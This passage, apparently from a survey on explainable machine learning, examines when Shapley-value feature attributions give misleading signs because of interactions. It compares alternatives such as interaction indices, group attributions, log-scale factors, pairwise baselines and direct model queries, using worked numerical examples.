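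The sign can become useful again when a user knows more about the model. Suppose the user knows that the output moves in only one direction as a given feature rises, whatever the other features are, but not which one. With a single baseline, the user can infer the direction from the sign of a non-zero attribution if they also know whether the feature is above or below its baseline. This follows from the non-negativity guarantee in the F1 section. The guarantee fails with background data, as it did for recall in that section.

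The theorem also proves less about sign-inconsistent attributions than it may seem to. Models A and B have only one feature, so there are no interactions, and in both models the attribution equals the removal effect of +3. Even so, curvature alone is enough to prevent a user from inferring the slope from the attribution.

When an attribution has the opposite sign to the removal effect, the cause is interaction between features. With two features, a feature's Shapley value fixes only the sum of its first-entry and removal effects. The −£100 for units sold in the first section came from a first-entry effect of −£300 and a removal effect of +£100. Another shop could have the same two profits and the same two attributions, but with effects of +£300 and −£500, so that the extra sales reduced this month's profit. If interactions can be any size, the attributions do not determine the sign of the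 removal effect.

### Equal shares of a product

Signs can also be right while the attributions show almost nothing about the individual features. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a product of $d$ independent features that each average zero. Until the last feature takes its actual value, at least one factor averages zero, and so does the product. The last feature to switch therefore gets the whole output. Each feature comes last in $1/d$ of the orders, so

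$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x)}{d} \quad \text{for every feature } i.$$

At (−10, −1, 0.5), the output is 5 and each feature gets about +1.67, although the slopes are −0.5, −5 and +10. The equal shares reflect the removal effects, which are all +5, but they don't distinguish the feature at −10 from the one at 0.5 or show that raising either of the first two features would lower the output.

Kumar and colleagues point out that if attributions did not have to be linear in the sense above, one could explain a linear model by splitting the gap equally among all the features that matter. Few people would accept that explanation, but Shapley values split the gap this way for this product.

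Another of their examples uses the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, whose single feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person at $x = 1$, whose output is 2, gets an attribution of +2. This person may take the plus sign as a reason to raise $x$ further, but 2 is the model's maximum, and any change in $x$ would lower the output.

### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of how much each feature's attribution leaves out. It uses every change in output from switching the feature to its actual value, one for each set of other features that may have switched first.

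To picture the calculation, let each set of switched features be a corner of a cube, with an edge between any two corners that differ by one feature. For feature $i$, write $\nabla_i v$ for the list of changes along its own edges, with zeros on all the other edges. If the feature always adds the same amount, some function on the corners has exactly these differences. If not, least squares finds the function $v_i$ whose differences $\nabla v_i$ come closest, and the residual is the remainder:

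$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i .$$

The Shapley value is the change in $v_i$ from no features switched to all features switched. The residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount regardless of the order in which features are switched.

With two features, the length of the residual is half the size of the joint part (the interaction). The removal effect is the attribution plus half the joint part, and the first-entry effect is the attribution minus half the joint part. The two effects therefore have opposite signs if the residual's length exceeds the attribution's absolute value. This happens for units sold, where the length is 200 and the attribution is −100, and for feature 1 of the product, where they are 1.5 and −0.5.

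Every sign flip with two features triggers this warning, but so do some attributions with the right sign. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office was occupied. For one reading, these were the average predictions:

| | Light unknown | Light 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Hour unknown | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Hour 10 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

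A light level of 320 raises the prediction by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is 10. Its Shapley value is −0.04, which has the right sign but makes light look unimportant. The residual is 0.20, five times the magnitude of the Shapley value.

They also construct an admissions model in which the attributions hide discrimination. The score is $g + d - 2dg$, where $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and $d$ is 1 or −1 for the two departments. Applicants need a score above 0 to be admitted. A woman applying to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying there scores 2. When both features average zero, her attributions for gender and department are both 0. Gender has a first-entry effect of +1, a removal effect of −1 and a residual of length 1.

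The residual doesn't show which way the feature pushed the output, so a reader can use it to question a sign but not to correct it. An exact calculation uses every subset of features, which limits it to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues caution that practitioners may find residuals as hard to interpret as Shapley values, and they did not test residuals with users.

### Smooth models and shallow trees

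Smoothness might seem likely to rule out the bad cases, since a smooth model can't jump between the reference and the input. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that it doesn't. They begin with a model of two yes-or-no features. With one choice of its parameter, the outputs are:

| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
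| Feature 1 = 0 | −5 | 3 |
| Feature 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), with all four inputs equally likely in the background, feature 1 gets an attribution of 0 and feature 2 gets +1. But changing feature 1 would raise the output from 1 to 3, while changing feature 2 would have no effect. Other parameter values can make the misplaced credit arbitrarily large. Létoffé and colleagues find the same kind of failure in models whose output changes at a limited rate and in infinitely differentiable models.

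A different line of work studies how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with all the models in a class that make the observed prediction, then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

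An attribution can rule out some models without being informative. For example, the slope of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so learning that it is zero at one input excludes only the trees that split exactly there. SHAP values are informative over trees of small depth, but not over the class of all decision trees.

Slopes do no better over the class of all differentiable functions. The proof almost reverses the construction of models A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the behaviour near the input and change it far away, whereas Günther and colleagues change a function only in a tiny region around the input, so that its slope there matches the one reported. The slope still correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it gives no information about the rest of the function.

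SHAP values can be made informative by reporting them with a region in which they stay nearly constant. In the paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues prove that this works if the region has positive probability and the permitted variation is small enough. The model's output then varies within the region by at most the sum of the permitted variations. But an informative explanation can still have a misleading sign. For example, SHAP values for a shallow tree are informative because they narrow down the possible trees, yet a shallow tree can contain a reversal like the one for the office light.

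### The reply that attributions answer another question

Defenders of attributions can accept all of these results and deny that they reveal a fault. An attribution divides the difference between an output and its reference among the features. Kumar and colleagues, though critics, give this reading when they say that Shapley values address the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" They add that people usually explain events by such contrasts.

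On this reading, +3 is correct for both A and B, because each output is 3 above its baseline value and there is only one feature to account for the difference. The +2 at the maximum of the curve is correct for the same reason. The user in Bilodeau and colleagues' test asked about a small change, which is a different question.

The same distinction applies to claims about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, SHAP and integrated gradients all credit suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. A model can use such a variable to remove noise from another feature. If one sensor records signal plus noise and a second records only the noise, the best model subtracts the second from the first. Crediting the second sensor describes the model correctly but would mislead a scientist who wanted to know which measurements are related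 to the signal.

Kumar and colleagues object to the contrastive reading for two reasons. The average output may not belong to any real case, which can make it an odd comparison. And a Shapley value averages over many contrasts, although people usually find some far more relevant than others. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow longer wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. In a beetle with both mutations, the temperature was necessary for the longer wings, but neither mutation was.

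Shapley values do better on this example than the objection suggests. If the reference has neither mutation and the wrong temperature, temperature gets ⅔ of the credit and each mutation gets ⅙. The ranking is sensible, but the two mutations share a third of the credit even though removing either one alone would change nothing.

The reply is convincing when a feature has no interactions, because its contribution to the gap is then a single number. With interactions, the contribution depends on the order of the changes, as it did for the shop's extra units. Defending the −£100 therefore requires a reason to average over the two orders. Averaging makes the shares add up, but that is not a reason to think the extra sales reduced profit.

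## Other ways to report the effect of interacting inputs

The loss-making firm from the section on ratios is a simple example for comparing the alternatives to a plain attribution. Its return on equity is −10%, against 60% at the reference firm. Profit alone accounts for −0.8 of the −0.7 gap, equity alone for −0.3 and the joint part for +0.4. Shapley values split the joint part evenly, giving −0.6 to profit and −0.1 to equity, although the larger equity raises this firm's return by 0.1.

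### Listing the joint part separately

One option is to print all three parts. They still add up to −0.7, and the joint part doesn't have to be split between the features. But the entry for equity is −0.3, which is further from the removal effect of +0.1 than the Shapley value was. The reader has to add the joint part to get the right sign (−0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1). Someone who looks only at the single-feature entries will be misled more than by the Shapley values.

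*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) proposes doing this addition for the reader. Each feature gets a standalone effect, an in-context effect and an interaction effect, which is the difference between the other two. The first two correspond to the first-entry and removal effects:

| | Standalone | Interaction | In context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Equity | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

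The table makes it easy to see that the effect of equity reverses. It needs only three numbers per feature, however many features interact. But it doesn't show which features cause a reversal, and the in-context effects don't add up to the gap.

An *interaction index* shows which features interact by giving a number to every group of features up to a chosen size. If groups are limited to single features and pairs, there are 55 numbers for 10 features and 465 for 30. Including every possible group raises the count to 1,023 for 10 features and more than a billion for 30.

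### Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

The rules that single out the Shapley value no longer determine a unique answer once groups of inputs get entries too, so several indices exist. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) and *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) each propose an index whose entries add up to the gap. For the firm, both indices give −0.8 and −0.3 for the single inputs and +0.4 for the pair. The older Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values and adds +0.4 for the pair, so its entries sum to −0.3 and equity still has −0.1.

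The two newer indices differ once there are three features, because a list that stops at pairs has no entry for a three-way interaction. Shapley-Taylor gives each single feature its first-entry effect and assigns all higher interactions to the pairs. For each pair, it measures the joint effect after the features that precede both in a random order have switched, then averages over orders. Faith-Shap chooses the entries so that, for any set of switched features, the entries within that set add up as closely as possible to the model's change in output. The sum must be exact when all features have switched.

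The product $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), against a baseline of zeros, shows the difference. Removing any one feature lowers the product from 1 to 0, so its true removal effect is 1. A reader would estimate that effect by adding the feature's own entry to the entries for the two pairs that include it, and the last column gives this sum.

| | Each feature | Each pair | Estimated removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
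| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | +⅓ | ⅔ |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | +½ | ⅚ |

Faith-Shap comes closer to the removal effect, but it gives every feature a negative entry in a model where raising a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the output. Including interactions only up to pairs can therefore also produce misleading signs.

The sign of a pair's interaction value can also depend on which interaction index is used. Tsai and colleagues describe a team of 11 people working on a task that needs at least two people. Each member adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because its members may not get along, so the full team produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. Shapley-Taylor assigns 0 to each person and +0.1 to each pair, while Faith-Shap assigns 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair.

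Tsai and colleagues prefer the second answer because it is close to the 1 and −0.1 in the payoff rule. It also better predicts the effect of removing a person. A team of ten would also produce 5.5, so losing one member changes nothing. One person's entry and their ten pair entries add up to about 0.04 under Faith-Shap, but to 1 under Shapley-Taylor. The +0.1 is defensible as an average, since it includes the large gain when a second person makes the task possible. Dhamdhere and colleagues accept that the entries for the largest groups on the list include interactions that don't belong to those groups, and note that a longer list reduces the problem.

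Computing the Shapley-Taylor index exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest either sampling feature orderings or computing the index only for features with large attributions. The second shortcut could drop features whose attributions are small because their separate and joint parts cancel. In the section on products, one such feature had an attribution of 0 but a removal effect of −0.4.

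### One attribution for a whole group

*Shapley Sets* gives interacting features a single shared attribution. For $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), feature 1 gets 1 and the pair of features 2 and 3 gets 2. For the firm, profit and equity together get −0.7. This shared attribution can't have the wrong sign, but it only repeats the gap the reader wanted explained.

The method finds its groups by checking whether switching two sets of features together changes the output by the sum of their separate effects. If the joint change differs from that sum by more than a threshold, the method keeps halving one of the sets until it finds the features responsible. The running time grows in proportion to $n \log n$ for $n$ features, far more slowly than the number of subsets. The completed groups do not interact with one another, so each group's first-entry effect, removal effect and Shapley value are equal.

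This guarantee requires each group to include every feature its members interact with. If feature 1 interacts with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, all three share one number. In a model where each of 20 features interacts with the next, the whole explanation is a single number. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) balances how well the groups represent the model against how complex the explanation is. It uses a statistical test to decide which interactions are significant. The groups can then be smaller, but they may interact with each other.

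An analyst can also choose groups by hand, as Sudjianto and Burakov did with balance, limit and utilization. *Why Groups Matter* proves that when such a group is treated as one player in the Shapley calculation, re-encoding the features inside it doesn't change its attribution, as long as no information is lost. In the credit score from the section on ratios, a low income contributed +10 and the debt-to-income ratio contributed −30. A group containing both gets −20, and would still get −20 if the model's second input were debt instead of the ratio.

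The *Owen value* divides a group's attribution among its members by averaging over the orders in which groups can switch and the orders in which members can switch within each group. If profit and equity are the only features and form one group, this is the ordinary Shapley calculation, and equity again gets an attribution of −0.1.

### Factors instead of shares

The numerator and denominator of a ratio do not interact on a logarithmic scale, because $\ln(n/d) = \ln n - \ln d$. *X-SHAP* (Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle, 2020) uses this to explain an output as a product. It computes Shapley values for the logarithm of the output and converts them into factors, so the reference output times all the factors equals the actual output. A factor above 1 means the feature raises the output relative to the reference.

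This works very well for the credit card applicant whose utilization is 90%, against the reference person's 75%. Instead of +225 and −210 percentage points, balance gets a factor of 6 and limit a factor of ⅕:

$$75\% \times 6 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 90\%.$$

The factor of 6 also correctly predicts the effect of reducing the balance. If the applicant reduced it to the reference person's $1,500, utilization would fall to a sixth of its current level, or 15%.

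The method also corrects the sign for the applicant who owes 15 and earns 10, whose debt had an attribution of −1.02. On the log scale, the reference is the geometric mean of the two background ratios, 20 and 0.02, which is about 0.63. Debt gets a factor of $15/\sqrt{20 \times 2} \approx 2.37$, and income gets $\sqrt{1 \times 100}/10 = 1$. The product 0.63 × 2.37 × 1 is the applicant's ratio, 1.5.

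But the factors explain why the applicant's ratio is more than twice the reference, while the original attributions explained why it was so low compared with the ordinary average of the background ratios, 10.01. Switching to factors can also reverse a sign that was already right. If someone owes 8 and earns 10, debt gets a factor of 1.26, because 8 is above the geometric mean of the background debts (6.3). On the original scale, debt's removal effect is −0.3, because 8 is below the ordinary average of those debts (11).

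The method fails for the loss-making firm because a negative return has no logarithm. We can still write down factors by hand, −⅓ for profit and ½ for equity, which give 60% × (−⅓) × ½ = −10%. But a factor of ½ usually means that the input lowered the return, and here it raises the return from −20% to −10%.

Adding a constant to make the output positive doesn't help either. If the output is 1 plus the return on equity, it is 1.6 for the reference firm and 0.9 for this one. The larger equity multiplies the output by 1.3/1.6 ≈ 0.81 if it switches first and by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 if it switches second. Equity's factor is the geometric mean of these, about 0.96, which is still on the wrong side of 1. The logarithm turns a product into a sum but doesn't separate the terms of a sum, so any model that adds a ratio to other terms still has interactions. Taking the logarithm can also create new interactions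 between terms that were additive before.

### Ignoring negative interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, set out to solve a different problem, which is that important features can get too little credit. Let $I_{ij}(T)$ be the extra amount that feature $i$ adds to the output when feature $j$ has joined the set $T$ of switched features. They show that the Shapley value is a feature's first-entry effect plus a weighted sum of these interactions, and they propose to count only the positive ones:

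$$\phi_i^{+} = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing) + \sum_{j \neq i} \; \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{d}\binom{d-1}{|T|}^{-1} \max\bigl(I_{ij}(T),\, 0\bigr).$$

Their example has eight features that can each be 0 or 1:

$$f = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3, 4x_4) + \max(6x_5, 6x_6, 6x_7, 7x_8).$$

Image classifiers contain similar functions in their max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values. With all features at 1 and a baseline of zeros, the output is 11, and features 4 and 8 supply the two maxima:

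| | Feature 4 | Feature 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Positive interactions only | 4 | 7 |
| Removal effect | 3 | 1 |

Chang and colleagues consider it counterintuitive that feature 8 gets less credit than feature 4. In their view, the other features in its group are redundant with it and lower its credit. Their values put feature 8 first, but the eight values add up to 32 instead of 11. The removal effects support the Shapley ranking, because feature 5, 6 or 7 can replace almost everything feature 8 supplies. Which ranking is better depends on whether the reader wants to know what a feature could do alone or what would be lost without it.

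The proposal leaves equity's attribution at −0.1 for this firm, because the joint part, +0.4, is positive and so is kept. If the two firms had profits of 10 and −30 instead of −10 and 30, all the signs would reverse. Equity's removal effect would be −0.1 and its Shapley value +0.1. Dropping the negative joint part would then move its attribution further in the wrong direction, to +0.3.

Ignoring negative interactions can also make a correct sign wrong. In the office example from the previous section, a light level of 320 had a Shapley value of −0.04 and a removal effect of −0.24. Without the negative interaction, its attribution becomes +0.16. Chang and colleagues warn that ignoring negative interactions could misrepresent a variable's influence in regression problems, where a fall in the output is meaningful. Their experiments used image and text classifiers and aimed to find the important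 regions or words.

### Comparing with one real case

Estate agents often value a house by starting from the price of a similar one and adjusting for the differences. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, apply the same idea to Shapley values, using one comparable case as the baseline instead of averaging over background data, so the reader can see which difference each number refers to. In one of their explanations, a house has 430 square feet less than its comparison house, which lowers the predicted price by about $27,000. Its traffic noise is two levels lower, which raises the price by about $38,000.

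The pairwise method was tested on a random forest model of house sales in King County, Washington. Price was expected to rise with floor area and building grade and to fall with traffic noise. For all three features, the pairwise method's attributions had the expected sign more often than those of the other methods. Its estimates of the value of an extra square foot also varied less, with a mean of $189 and a standard deviation of $139, compared with a mean of $172 and a standard deviation of $239 for a version of SHAP that averages over background data.

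Part of this advantage comes from the test's design. When two houses had the same value for a feature, only an attribution of exactly zero counted as correct, which is what a pairwise attribution always gives. For the other methods, Xu, Chau and Burden compared the two houses' separate SHAP values, whose difference also reflects interactions with other features. In addition, the expected signs describe the housing market rather than the model, so a correct explanation of a badly trained model would score poorly.

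Random pairs of houses gave a mean estimate of $190 per square foot, with a standard deviation of $135, almost the same as pairs of similar houses. In a separate analysis, however, the attributions followed the expected directions more consistently when the houses were more alike.

Using a single baseline explains much of the benefit, because it rules out the sign flips that averaging over background data caused for debt and recall. It isn't enough for return on equity, which can rise or fall with equity. The firm's equity already gets −0.1 from a single comparison, so the comparison firm must be chosen with care. Against a firm with a loss of 12 and equity of 80, equity gets +0.0275, close to its removal effect of +0.025.

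Xu, Chau and Burden caution that an unusual case may have no suitable match, especially when there are many features. Counterfactual SHAP, the method from the section on loan refusals that uses accepted neighbours, also depends on good matches. The ideal match differs in only one feature, which then gets credit for the whole gap. An analyst with access to the model can create such a match instead of searching for one.

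### Asking the model directly

The simplest report gives the output after one feature changes. The firm's return is −10% now, but would be −20% with the reference firm's equity and 30% with the reference firm's profit. With a single reference, this takes one extra run of the model per feature. A curve gives more detail. With the loss held at 10, the return is −20% with equity of 50, −10% with 100 and −5% with 200. Explanation cards and recommended actions, both described in the section on readers, rely on queries of this kind.

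These numbers have the right sign by definition, since they are the removal effect and the model's actual response. Like the shop's removal effects, they do not add up. Made separately, the two changes move the return by −10 and +40 points, which sum to +30, but made together they raise it by 70. Printing the resulting outputs, as above, can avoid confusion because readers don't expect outputs to add up.

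Separate queries can also miss redundancy among features. In the max example, removing feature 5, 6 or 7 alone does not change the output, and removing feature 8 alone lowers it by only 1, yet removing all four lowers it by 7. Checking every pair would not reveal this, because at least two of the four features would always remain. The analyst has to suspect that these four features are redundant and test them together.

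Changing one input can also change another. If the firm had earned 30 instead of losing 10 and had kept the money, its equity would be 140 instead of 100. Its return would then be about 21%, not 30%. The query that holds equity fixed gives the formula's correct output, but for a different firm from the one the manager has in mind.

Changing one feature can also create an input that could never occur. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) gives the example of a bicycle rental model with separate columns for month and season, where changing only the month can produce July in winter. The paper's visual tool avoids this by using only real records. To draw a curve for a winter weekend, it selects records similar to the current one in those features and plots their average prediction by hour of the day.

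Such a curve compares different cases instead of changing the inputs of a single case. Kleinau and colleagues illustrate this with a model of survival on the Titanic. Passengers in first class were probably also privileged in other ways, so the difference between classes in the curve includes the effects of those advantages. The comparison can be useful for understanding the data, but it doesn't show what the model would predict for the same passenger in another class. When the link between columns is exact, as with debt, income and their ratio, an analyst can recalculate the dependent column after each change.

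### Whether these displays help readers

Kleinau and colleagues tested their tool with five people experienced in machine learning. All five struggled with the view that separates a newly added feature's own effect from its interaction with the features already selected, though three eventually felt they understood it. The tool scored 82 out of 100 overall on a standard usability questionnaire, so the difficulty was specific to that view.

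All five also frequently changed feature values to see how the prediction moved. This suggests that people who know the field find it natural to query a model directly, but the study was very small and had no comparison group.

The evidence for other readers is less encouraging. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people learned how a decision tree worked from answers to "Why?", "Why not?", "How to?" or "What if?" questions. The "Why?" answers gave the best understanding. Participants in the survey by Kaufman and colleagues did poorly with curves showing how the output changes as one feature varies. Neither result shows which display is best for predicting the direction of a change. A fair test would give one group of readers an ordinary attribution, another a list with the joint part and a third a direct query, all for the same case, then ask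 every group what happens when one feature changes.

### What to state beside the sign

Whatever the method, a signed number is hard to interpret without its assumptions. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The right-hand column below fills it in for the −0.1 for equity:

| What to report | For the loss-making firm |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Return on equity, for one firm |
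| Features and how they are displayed | Profit and equity separately, with signs |
| Reference | One firm with a profit of 30 and equity of 50 |
| What replaces an absent feature | The reference firm's value |
| Path or orders | Both orders, with equal weight |
| Guarantees that hold or fail | The attributions add up to −0.7; the sign need not match the removal effect |
| Approximation and randomness | None; exact from four outputs |
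| Sanity checks | Not applicable, since the formula has no trained parameters |
| Faithfulness and stability | Equity's sign turns positive if the loss exceeds 30 |
| Known failure modes | A loss-making reference firm would also give equity a positive sign |

The sanity checks test whether an attribution changes when someone randomizes the model's parameters or its training labels. If it hardly changes, it can't reveal much about what the model has learned. The choice of baseline is especially important. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which changing the baseline from zeros to the average input could reverse the signs of most features' integrated gradients, for the same model and input.

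They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and none of its ten items includes reporting the removal effect. Some of the recommended faithfulness measures do reset features and record the output, but they condense the results into a single score. The accompanying table of failure modes includes correlated features and unrealistic inputs, but not interactions within the model. A researcher could therefore complete the checklist and still report −0.1 for equity without any warning. Adding each feature's removal effect next to its attribution would expose the conflict, and exact Shapley calculations already produce the outputs needed to compute these effects.
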